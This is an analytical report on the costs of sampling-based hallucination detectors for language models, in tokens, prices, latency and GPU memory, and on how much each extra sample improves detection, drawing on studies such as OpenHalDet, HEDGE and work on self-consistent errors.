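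The number of entailment tests grows too. Each claim takes between 36 and 72 tests, because there are four texts to group for each question (the three answers and the original claim). DeBERTa runs these tests here, so they add no LLM tokens, but if an LLM ran them, they would outnumber all the other calls.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried showing the model the preceding text and the claim, then asking whether the claim was likely to be true. This simpler check takes one call per claim instead of 20, but it was worse at detecting errors.

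Chauhan and colleagues tested long answers that averaged about 32 claims. They drew ten samples of each whole answer and compared every claim with those same ten samples, which takes about 320 entailment checks per answer. Farquhar's procedure would need 641 calls for 32 claims. It uses more LLM calls because it generates new answers for every question about every claim.

### Hidden reasoning and long documents

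Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before their answer, though users may see only a summary of these steps or nothing. If this reasoning takes *H* tokens, the base response uses *P* + *H* + *L* tokens and the samples use *N*(*P* + *H* + *L*). The samples still use *N* times as many tokens as the base response, but each one uses far more tokens than it would without reasoning.

In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tested sampling detectors on seven reasoning models and noted that a single answer can already take thousands of tokens. They drew ten samples per question, which takes roughly ten times as much generation as a single answer. Ten samples for each of their 5,455 combinations of question and model would mean about 55,000 reasoning traces. Three of the models returned only compressed summaries of their reasoning, so counting the visible text would have underestimated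 *H*.

Adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning to each response increases the one-sentence base response in the running example from 100 tokens to 2,100, and its ten samples from 1,000 tokens to 21,000 in total. The ratio for prompted SelfCheckGPT falls from 28 to about 11, because the verdicts compare only the final answers and make up a small part of the total.

That assumes the model still gives its verdicts without reasoning. If it uses 2,000 tokens to reason about each verdict, the ratio rises to about 20 for a one-sentence answer and 62 for a five-sentence answer. The five-sentence answer needs 50 verdicts, so the reasoning alone takes 100,000 tokens.

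Retrieved documents add *D* tokens to the prompt, so the base response uses *P* + *D* + *L* tokens. The effect on the detector's token use depends on how many of its calls must include the documents. The following table adds 4,000 tokens of documents to the five-sentence example, bringing the base response to 4,380 tokens.

| Design | Extra LLM tokens | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, compared by a small model | 43,800 | 10 |
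| Ten samples, with an LLM verdict on each sentence and sample | 66,850 | 15 |
| One verdict per sentence, each reading the documents | 20,555 | 4.7 |
| One verdict on the whole answer, reading the documents | 4,391 | 1.0 |
| An LLM extracts claims, and a small model checks them against the documents | about 740 | 0.2 |

The last row assumes that the extracted claims are about as long as the answer. It describes a design similar to the detector in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, which makes one LLM call that takes only the answer as input. A model with 435 million parameters then compares the claims with chunks of the source document. The paper's version of SelfCheckGPT generates five new summaries, so the LLM processes the full document five times.

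The small model still runs more times as the answer and the document get longer. The detector splits the document into up to 31 chunks, so an answer with ten claims could need up to 310 passes through the small model. The cost ratio of 0.2 doesn't include these passes.

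## What do the extra tokens cost in money, time and memory?

At late-2026 prices, checking a million short answers with ten samples each adds about $7,600 to a daily bill of $760, because the detector uses ten times as many tokens as the base responses. With a long document in the prompt, the detector still uses ten times the tokens, but it can cost as little as 1.5 times as much as the base responses. How long the user waits depends mostly on how many calls have to wait for other calls to finish.

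### Input and output prices

On 25 November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company's mid-range model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from 21 November, gave the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. Each company's most expensive current model cost four times as much for both input and output.

When the prompt is short, samples are mostly output tokens, while verification calls are nearly all input. Input tokens are cheaper, so a detector that relies on verdicts costs less per token than one that relies on samples. The table applies the $2 and $10 prices to the example from the previous section, with a 30-token prompt and 70 tokens per sentence of the answer.

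| Detector | Sentences in the answer | Token ratio | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, compared by a small model | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten rewordings, with an LLM verdict on each | 1 | 23 | 14 |
| Ten samples, with LLM verdicts | 1 | 28 | 15 |
| Ten samples, with LLM verdicts | 5 | 71 | 23 |

For the one-sentence answer, the verdicts on the samples use more tokens than the samples (1,810 versus 1,000) but cost about half as much ($0.0037 versus $0.0076).

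A cheaper model could also give the verdicts. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5, so using it would cut the cost of the verdicts to about $0.0002, though Haiku might judge less well. It is harder to use another model for the samples, because they are meant to show how uncertain the original model is.

### A million short answers a day

On Sonnet 5.5, a 30-token question with a 70-token answer costs $0.00076, and output accounts for 92% of that. The next table shows the daily cost of a million such answers per day at Anthropic's November prices, with and without a detector that draws ten samples.

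| Model | Base responses | Ten samples each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $38 | $380 | $418 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $760 | $7,600 | $8,360 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,520 | $15,200 | $16,720 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $3,040 | $30,400 | $33,440 |

The detector would raise the annual Sonnet bill from about $277,000 to $3.1 million. Checking Haiku's answers costs half as much as generating Sonnet's answers without checking them, so the choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of detector.

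These costs exclude the entailment model and any hidden reasoning before the answer, which providers charge for as output. If each response included 2,000 reasoning tokens, the base responses on Sonnet would cost $20,760 a day and the samples would cost $207,600.

Checks that can wait are cheaper. Anthropic halves its prices for batch requests, which it processes later, so the ten samples on Sonnet would cost $3,800. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests that can take up to two hours and 40% off those that can take up to eight, so the same samples on GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $5,320 or $4,560. A delayed check can't stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, but it is good enough for measuring how often a chatbot is wrong.

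OpenAI's faster "Ultrafast" service for GPT-6.2 Sol costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. At those rates, the ten samples would cost $22,800 a day, then $45,600 a day.

### Long documents and prompt reuse

Sending the same prompt ten times is wasteful because the model repeats the same work each time. For every token in the prompt, the model computes numbers called key and value states, which it uses to take earlier text into account when processing later tokens. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* gives the example of "river" and "bank". Once the model has encoded the link between the two words in these states, it doesn't need to recompute the link for each new word.

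One way to share this work is to request several answers at once. OpenAI's *n* setting allows up to 128 answers per prompt. According to *How does `n` parameter work in chat completions?*, a thread on the company's user forum, customers pay for the prompt once and for each answer separately. But newer OpenAI models don't support the setting, so ten samples from those models take ten requests.

The alternative is prompt caching, in which the provider stores the prompt's key and value states and reuses them when a later request begins with the same text. This suits sampling well because every sample uses the same prompt. On both Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, storing a prompt costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and each later read costs 0.05 times the ordinary price. Anthropic keeps the stored prompt for at least five minutes, and OpenAI keeps it for at least 30.

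Suppose each of the million questions comes with a different 4,000-token document, so the prompt has 4,030 tokens and the answer still has 70. The call that produces the base response stores the prompt, and the ten samples reuse it.

| | Tokens, billions | Daily cost without reuse | Daily cost with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base responses | 4.1 | $8,760 | $10,775 |
| Ten samples each | 41 | $87,600 | $11,030 |
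| Total | 45.1 | $96,360 | $21,805 |

Without caching, the samples cost ten times as much as the base responses. With caching, adding the detector raises the bill from $8,760 to $21,805, an increase of about 150%. Batch processing without caching would still cost $43,800 for the samples, so for long prompts caching saves far more than batch processing.

The saving depends on when the detector sends its requests. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says the company stores a prompt only after the response to it begins. *Prompt Caching (beta)*, a 2025 version of that guidance, advises customers to wait for the first response before sending parallel requests. If a detector sent all eleven requests at once and Anthropic charged each one for storing the prompt, the daily total would be about $118,500, more than without caching.

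A request can also miss the stored prompt if it reaches a machine that doesn't hold it. OpenAI warns in guidance from 23 November 2026 that the states are stored on individual machines and that traffic above 15 requests a minute can spill over to others. A burst of 20 samples would exceed that rate, though ten might not. In the example, a sample that misses costs eight to ten times as much as one that hits.

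Verification calls can reuse a document too, but only if everything before it is identical in both prompts. If the original prompt begins with "Answer the question" and the verification prompt with "Check this claim", the model has to process the document again. Placing the document first in both prompts avoids this.

OpenAI's caching discount requires a prompt of at least 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models, so it doesn't lower the bill for short answers. Padding a prompt of a few hundred tokens to reach that minimum can make repeated requests cheaper. Eleven requests with a 200-token prompt cost as much as 2,200 ordinary input tokens. Padding the prompt to 1,024 tokens would increase the input to 11,264 tokens, but with caching it would cost as much as 1,792 ordinary tokens. OpenAI suggests filling the space with useful instructions or examples and measuring whether this saves money.

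These figures go out of date quickly. On 27 September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.20 per million stored tokens for GPT-6 Sol, twice the November price for GPT-6.2 Sol. At the September price, the $21,805 bill would have been $25,835.

### The price of one long verdict

A single call can cost as much as ten short samples. *HalluJudge* asks a model to score, from 0 to 4, how far a comment on a code change departs from the code, and to explain the score briefly. This "direct assessment" cost an average of $0.009 with Gemini 3 and $0.004 with GPT-5.1, while ten samples of the short answer on Sonnet 5.5 cost $0.0076. The costs are similar because the code takes up far more tokens than a one-line question does.

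The Gemini figure looks slightly high. At the paper's listed prices of $2 and $12 per million tokens, even the highest average token counts would cost $0.0077. The GPT-5.1 figure agrees with that model's listed prices.

Atlassian, the software company whose code was used in the test, has a tool that writes more than 40,000 review comments a month. Checking 40,000 comments by direct assessment would cost $160 to $360.

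More elaborate instructions improved detection only slightly. In the "tree of thoughts" version, the model generates arguments for and against the comment fitting the code, then matches each claim to lines of code before deciding. This raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.85 with Gemini 3 and added $0.005 per comment. With GPT-5.1, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.76 and the cost nearly tripled. The test had only 143 comments, so these gains could be due to chance. The paper's abstract lists an F1 of 0.85 with a cost of $0.009 per comment, but the tree of thoughts version that reached 0.85 cost about $0.014.

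### Computation and waiting

Ten samples require generating about ten times as many tokens as one answer, but they don't have to take ten times as long. The samples don't depend on each other or on the base response, so they can all run in parallel, starting as soon as the provider has stored the prompt.

A detector can't judge text until the model has written it. SelfCheckGPT can't compare a sentence with a sample until both exist, and MetaQA can't judge a restatement until the model has produced it. The delay therefore depends on the number of rounds, where a round is a group of calls that can run at the same time.

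Suppose a model takes 0.3 seconds to start writing and then writes 50 tokens a second. The 70-token base response takes 1.7 seconds. The table shows how much longer the user would wait for each check to finish.

| Detector | Extra tokens | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, one after another | 1,000 | 17 seconds |
| Ten samples, alongside the base response | 1,000 | Close to zero |
| The same, followed by parallel LLM verdicts | 2,810 | 0.3 seconds |
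| Ten rewordings, followed by parallel LLM verdicts | 2,310 | 7.6 seconds |

The rewording detector uses fewer tokens than the one with samples and verdicts but takes much longer, because the model writes each list of rewordings in a single call. If each list has five 70-token rewordings, the model writes 350 tokens one after another. Making ten separate calls, one per rewording, would cut the wait to about 2 seconds but repeat the instructions ten times, adding 2,000 tokens. MetaQA's real rewordings were probably shorter, which would also shorten its wait.

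The claim-by-claim detector from Farquhar and colleagues makes about 144 calls for a short biography, but by running calls in parallel it could finish in as few as three rounds, one to list the claims, one to write the questions and one to answer them.

The wait is longer than these figures suggest because a detector can't finish until its slowest sample does. A single sample with a long answer, or an extra minute of reasoning, delays the whole check.

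Parallel samples are fast because they share each reading of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, has to read all the weights from memory to generate one token, but if ten samples run together, one reading serves all ten. The additional arithmetic takes little extra time on a lightly loaded GPU. On a busy one, the samples compete with other users' requests, so someone has to wait or the operator has to buy more GPUs.

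### Memory

Each sample also takes up memory while the model writes it, because the model keeps key and value states for every token so far. The amount depends on the model's design. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, has 28 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that makes:

2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 114,688 bytes per token

A 100-token sample, including its prompt, therefore takes about 11 megabytes, and ten samples take about 115. The model's weights take far more, about 6.4 gigabytes, but they only need to be loaded once for any number of samples.

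With the 4,000-token document, ten samples need 4.7 gigabytes of memory if each keeps its own copy of the prompt's states. If they share one copy, they need 0.54 gigabytes, including 0.46 for the prompt. The samples can't share states for their reasoning, because each sample's reasoning is different. In a model of the same design, 2,000 tokens of reasoning per sample would add about 2.3 gigabytes for ten samples.

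An entailment model needs its own memory while the detector is running. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 million weights takes 0.8 gigabytes and one with 1.5 billion takes 3 gigabytes, plus some working space for the texts it compares. When customers use a large model over the internet, the provider supplies the memory for the samples, but the customers usually have to run the entailment model themselves.

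### Measured costs in OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues measured these costs in June 2026 as part of their benchmark, OpenHalDet. They ran Llama-3.2-3B on a single Nvidia H800 GPU, with up to 100 examples each from ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), CoQA (questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks).

The table gives averages over the four datasets. Total time is for up to 100 answers and includes collecting the evidence, such as the samples, but apparently not generating the base responses. Scoring time covers only the final step, after the evidence has been collected.

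| Detector | Extra calls per answer | Extra tokens written per answer | Total time, seconds | Scoring time per answer, milliseconds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.773 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 3.2 | 10.9 | 0.05 | 0.577 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 68.3 | 173.9 | 0.20 | 0.748 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 5 | 224.3 | 435.3 | 0.03 | 0.815 |
| Lexical similarity | 5 | 224.3 | 435.3 | 5.62 | 0.768 |
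| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 5 | 224.3 | 441.1 | 50.81 | 0.770 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224.3 | 443.8 | 74.02 | 0.644 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the words of the model's answer were, using probabilities the model has already computed. Length-normalised entropy averages a similar measure over five samples, adjusting for their length. Lexical similarity compares the samples' wording. Self-evaluation uses the model to assess whether its own answer is true.

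The detectors spend nearly all their time generating text. Semantic entropy took about 4.4 seconds per answer, and scoring took less than 2% of that time. The number of calls is a poor predictor of time. Self-evaluation and stated confidence each make one call, but self-evaluation generated 21 times as many tokens and took 16 times as long.

Semantic entropy took about 100 times as long as perplexity, but perplexity's 4.5 seconds cover only the small amount of work done after the answer has been generated. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that semantic entropy makes a chatbot 100 times as expensive to run. Generating five samples should take about five times as long as generating the base response.

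The samples also seem to have run one after another, since they were generated at about 52 tokens a second, not much faster than the 39 a second for the single self-evaluation call. Running all five in parallel could cut the wait to about a second per answer.

At the measured speed, drawing five samples for each of a million answers would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, or 50 GPUs running for a full day. Scoring them with semantic entropy would take another 21 hours on one GPU. With software that serves many requests at once, the sampling would need far fewer GPUs, but the entailment model would still need regular GPU capacity at this volume.

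The original table's total time for SAR, which weights samples by how similar they are to one another, is misleading because it seems to leave out the sampling. The table lists 5.1 seconds for SAR, along with the highest AUROC, 0.848. But SAR also needs five samples, which took the other detectors more than 430 seconds to collect.

The detection scores are weak evidence that sampling is worth the extra money, time and memory. Length-normalised entropy beat perplexity by 0.04, SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model roughly tied with perplexity, and semantic entropy did much worse. But these scores appear to come from the small timing runs, where SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, scores 0.583, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 on the same types of task in the full benchmark.

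The full benchmark gives a fairer comparison for the same model:

| Detector | Extra calls | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

On question answering, using five samples did no better than perplexity. On mathematics and code, length-normalised entropy clearly outperformed perplexity, but self-evaluation scored higher than both with only one call. The code results are the least certain because one of the two code datasets had only 33 test examples. The 95% confidence intervals on that dataset were 0.30 to 0.77 for perplexity and 0.52 to 0.86 for length-normalised entropy.

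## How much does each extra query improve detection?

The first extra sample or two usually improve detection much more than later ones. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that combines the model's stated confidence with agreement between samples. On mathematics, going from one answer to two raised AUROC from 0.713 to 0.842, and six more answers raised it only to 0.884. More samples don't help if the model repeats the same falsehood every time.

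### Why the gains shrink

A sampling detector estimates how often the model would contradict its base response if it answered again. More samples make this estimate more precise but add no new kind of evidence. If the true rate is *d*, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, its typical distance from *d*) is √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*N*) for *N* samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. At a true rate of 30%, the standard error is 20 percentage points with five samples, 14 with ten and 10 with 20.

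Extra queries make a detector's score more precise, but this improves AUROC only if it changes how the detector ranks the answers. Suppose samples contradict right answers 10% of the time and wrong answers 50% of the time, and the detector scores each answer by the share of samples that contradict it. With ten samples, five contradict a typical wrong answer and one contradicts a typical right answer. The detector rarely ranks them in the wrong order, so more samples would improve AUROC only slightly.

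The table shows the resulting AUROC, first if all wrong answers behave this way, then if the model repeats 30% of them as consistently as its right answers.

| Samples | All wrong answers vary | 30% of wrong answers are repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.85 |

If the model repeats 30% of its errors in every sample, AUROC cannot exceed 0.85 with any number of samples, because the detector can only guess on those errors (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85). Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 20 doubles the tokens and adds about 0.01 to AUROC. The rates here are invented, and a better estimator could reach a higher AUROC with only a few samples, but the 0.85 limit would still apply.

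### Gains on medical images

*HEDGE* measures this curve using 451 questions about radiology images, put to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that reads images, with the number of samples varied from 1 to 30. It compares semantic entropy with two other scores, RadFlag and VASE. RadFlag is the share of samples that differ in meaning from the base response. VASE also uses answers about slightly rotated, recoloured or noisy copies of the image, and compares the spread of meanings with and without the distortion.

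| Samples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| RadFlag | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| VASE | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

These figures are for the default prompt, with an entailment model grouping the answers. Semantic entropy starts at 0.50 because a single sample has no spread to measure. It reaches nearly nine-tenths of its total gain by five samples.

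The developers recommend 10 to 15 samples, since taking more typically adds at most 0.01 to 0.02 to the detection score, which they say could be noise. Detection kept improving for longer when the model answered with only a label, such as "yes" or "polyp". For those answers, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.76 with ten samples to 0.79 with 20.

For VASE, "ten samples" means ten answers about the original image and ten about distorted copies, so the recommended setting takes 20 to 30 calls. The distorted copies seem to add something that resampling doesn't, since when both methods were limited to two calls, VASE beat semantic entropy on three of the four answer styles tested and tied on the fourth.

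### Errors that the model repeats

A model can get a question wrong even when it is able to answer it correctly. In *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt also told it to be truthful and accurate.

Suppose the model answers "Arctic fox" 99% of the time under this second prompt. All ten samples will then match the base response in 90% of checks, and all 20 will match in 82%. Semantic entropy is exactly 0 whenever all the samples match. With unlimited samples it would settle at 0.056, but so would the entropy for a right answer that the model gives 99% of the time. The detector couldn't tell the two answers apart, even though it would have measured the model's certainty almost perfectly.

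Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested detectors on errors like this. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. For each model and dataset, they built two test sets. Both included correct answers, but one had only self-consistent errors and the other had only errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

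| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy's poor performance follows almost directly from Tan and colleagues' choice of errors that never varied across samples. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so semantic entropy rates them as riskier than these errors, and AUROC can fall below 0.5. The other two rows are more informative because those detectors don't rely on agreement between samples, yet both still did worse on the self-consistent errors.

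This problem may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. In the invented example above, raising that share from 30% to 60% would lower the ceiling on AUROC from 0.85 to 0.70. The exact share is uncertain because the nine models are older than today's best, and sampling at temperature 1 would probably make some of the self-consistent errors vary.

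To find confident errors on questions a model could answer, Simhi and colleagues took questions it had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again under differently worded prompts. Of the wrong answers, 9% to 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Measured by semantic entropy, the share on two datasets was 11% and 20% for Mistral-7B, and 23% and 31% for the version trained to follow instructions. The cutoff for high certainty was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so a loose threshold doesn't explain the result.

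Changing the prompt can expose some of these errors. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the high-certainty errors under any two prompt styles overlapped by only 13% to 27%, again using semantic entropy. This gives some support to designs that reword the material, such as MetaQA, although MetaQA rewords the answer ten times and leaves the question unchanged.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. When a model repeats an error, querying a different model is therefore more likely to expose it than sampling the same model an eleventh time.

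In long answers, one error can make the next one harder to catch. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The follow-on claims outnumbered the first ones by 10,900 to 2,858.

A likely reason is that the model writes each later claim with the earlier falsehood in its context. If a biography gives the wrong birthplace for a chemist, for example, the model may then name the same local school in every sample. The comparison covers only false claims, though. Entropy may also be lower on true claims late in an answer, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean a lower AUROC.

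### Five passes compared with none

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared detectors that use five extra passes through the model with one that supposedly needs none. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, giving 600 answers to test the detectors on.

| Detector | Extra passes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 5 | 0.688 |
| Agreement between samples | 5 | 0.638 |
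| Entailment check | 0 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.527 |

In self-evaluation, the model rates its confidence in each claim in its answer from 1 to 10. The entailment check compares those claims with the available evidence. With five passes, self-evaluation scored 0.104 higher than the entailment check, and semantic entropy scored 0.057 lower.

Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.527 only because Cherif reversed its scores, which had rated right answers as slightly riskier than wrong ones. Without the reversal, the AUROC would have been 0.473. Cherif's explanation is that these small models tended to converge on common misconceptions when they were wrong and to vary more when they were right. If so, this is another case of repeated errors.

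The pass counts should be read with some caution. Cherif uses a prompted LLM to extract the claims for the entailment check, so the check uses extra tokens unless the count leaves that step out. The self-evaluation formula uses ratings of only one answer, so it's unclear what all five passes are for.

Pooling the three datasets also makes the AUROC figures hard to interpret. The models got 93% of the answers wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge. A detector that scored answers only by dataset, with TruthfulQA rated most likely to be wrong and ARC-Challenge least likely, would have an AUROC of about 0.91, well above every real detector in the table.

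The ranking differs on individual datasets. On Natural Questions, agreement scored 0.64, self-evaluation 0.56 and the entailment check 0.41. On TruthfulQA, self-evaluation scored 0.71, agreement 0.68 and the entailment check 0.62. Sampling therefore beat the entailment check by 0.23 on Natural Questions but only 0.06 on TruthfulQA. Cherif tested the sampling detectors only with five samples, so we can't tell from these results how much each sample contributed.

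### Two reasoning traces or eight

How much each sample helps matters most for reasoning models, because every sample is a complete reasoning trace. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. They tested three open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks. Three were in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects such as engineering and economics, and six in a humanities group that included law and business.

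For each question, the researchers generated ten answers, each with a stated confidence out of 100. They repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of the ten and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of lucky draws. In each draw, they checked the most common answer, breaking ties at random.

Agreement was the share of samples that gave this answer, and stated confidence was the average confidence stated in those samples. The combined score was the average of the two. The table shows AUROC by the number of samples.

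| Tasks | Score | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
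| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score with two samples beat either signal alone with eight samples. The second sample helps so much because it makes it possible to measure agreement between samples. Using it only to average the stated confidence added about 0.02.

Agreement between two samples is a crude measure by itself because it can only be 100% or 50%. Many questions therefore tie, and stated confidence separates them. If two samples match and both state 90% confidence, the combined score is 0.95, and if they match at 60% confidence, it is 0.80. If they conflict and the chosen answer has 90% confidence, it is 0.70. As the number of samples grows, agreement and stated confidence rank the questions more similarly, so combining them adds less.

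If one sample counts as the base response, two samples have a cost ratio of about 1 and eight have a ratio of about 7. On mathematics, the first extra sample raised AUROC by 0.129, while the next six added an average of 0.007 each. In science and the humanities, the first extra sample added 0.064 and the next six added between 0.003 and 0.004 each.

At the Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier, adding a second 2,000-token reasoning trace for each of a million short answers would cost $20,760 a day. Going from two traces to eight would cost about $124,600 more a day and raise AUROC by 0.042 on mathematics and about 0.02 on the other tasks. Two traces are clearly the better value unless a missed error is very expensive.

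Part of the gain on mathematics comes from AIME, a competition that supplied only 60 problems but counts for a third of the average. On those problems, the second trace raised AUROC from 0.664 to 0.895. On the other two mathematics tasks, it raised AUROC by an average of 0.079, which is still about 12 times what each later trace added there.

Better prompt wording can also replace some of the sampling. In a separate comparison, Del and colleagues found that a plain request for a confidence score reached 0.732 on mathematics, compared with 0.694 for the more elaborate wording in their main experiment. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from the last six traces. However, the plain wording did slightly worse on the humanities tasks.

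Agreement between samples may be a weaker signal for reasoning models than for others. With the same total number of tokens, agreement separated gpt-oss-20b's right answers from its wrong ones less well when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. A model that reasons at length can already consider and reject several possible answers within one sample, so further samples may reveal less.

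### How the labels can change the result

AUROC depends on labels that mark each answer as right or wrong, which researchers often assign automatically. A common method is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words appear in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. Researchers typically count an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3.

This can mislabel answers in both directions. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is the city of Paris" matches on only one of its nine words, so it scores 0.2 and counts as wrong. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the answer "1 October 1989" scores 0.67 and counts as right. Long answers are especially likely to count as wrong, so a detector that mainly responds to length can look better than it is.

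*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE and an LLM judge with human verdicts on 200 answers, deliberately including many on which the two methods disagreed. Both methods identified 96% of the wrong answers. But people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" verdicts, compared with 74% of the LLM judge's.

The choice of labels can decide whether sampling looks worthwhile. For Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, perplexity scored 0.852 with ROUGE labels and semantic entropy with ten samples scored 0.836, so the extra samples appeared not to help. With labels from the LLM judge, perplexity fell to 0.584 and semantic entropy to 0.729, which put sampling ahead by 0.145. *The Illusion of Progress* reports perplexity's fall as 45.9%, but that figure divides the difference by the lower score. The fall is 31% of the original score. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the labels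 moved both detectors' average scores by only about 0.01.

This problem is less likely to affect the results from Del and colleagues, because most of their questions were multiple choice and the rest had numerical answers. The HalluScan results may be more susceptible, because Cherif appears to have labelled answers by matching them to reference answers. That could explain part of the 93% error rate on TruthfulQA.

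Even with the LLM judge's labels, some very simple measures detected hallucinations almost as well as semantic entropy. The table gives average AUROC over three question-answering datasets, with five example answers in each prompt.

| Detector | Extra samples | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Average length of the samples | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
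| Length of one answer | 0 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.784 | 0.635 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length alone helped somewhat to detect them. Averaging the length over ten samples came within 0.02 of semantic entropy on Mistral, but it needs the same samples, so it saves almost no tokens. The length of a single answer needs no extra tokens, and it trailed semantic entropy by 0.10 on Llama and 0.04 on Mistral. Compared with perplexity, which also needs no extra tokens, using ten samples scored 0.10 higher on Mistral and 0.01 lower on Llama.

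## Can the same detection be had with fewer queries?

A sampling detector can often work with little more than half its usual samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) matched the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy using 59% of the samples on average. Sending only the doubtful answers to a token-intensive check can save much more, but errors in answers that looked safe then never reach that check.

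### A better estimate from the same samples

The discrete version of semantic entropy estimates each meaning's probability by counting samples, which is crude when there are few of them. Three identical samples give an entropy of exactly 0, as if the model could never answer differently.

Ciosek and colleagues treat the true probabilities as unknown and describe what the samples reveal about them with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of numbers that add up to 1. Each possible meaning starts with a weight α, and each sample adds 1 to the weight of its meaning. If meaning *j* ends up with weight *a*ⱼ and all the weights add up to *A*, then:

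expected entropy = ψ(*A* + 1) − Σ (*a*ⱼ / *A*) × ψ(*a*ⱼ + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number *n*, ψ(*n* + 1) equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* minus a constant that cancels out of the formula.

Suppose only two meanings are possible and α is 1, which makes every split of the probability between them equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). Three identical samples bring the weights to 4 and 1, so *A* is 5:

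(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) − 4/5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) − 1/5 × 1 = 5/12

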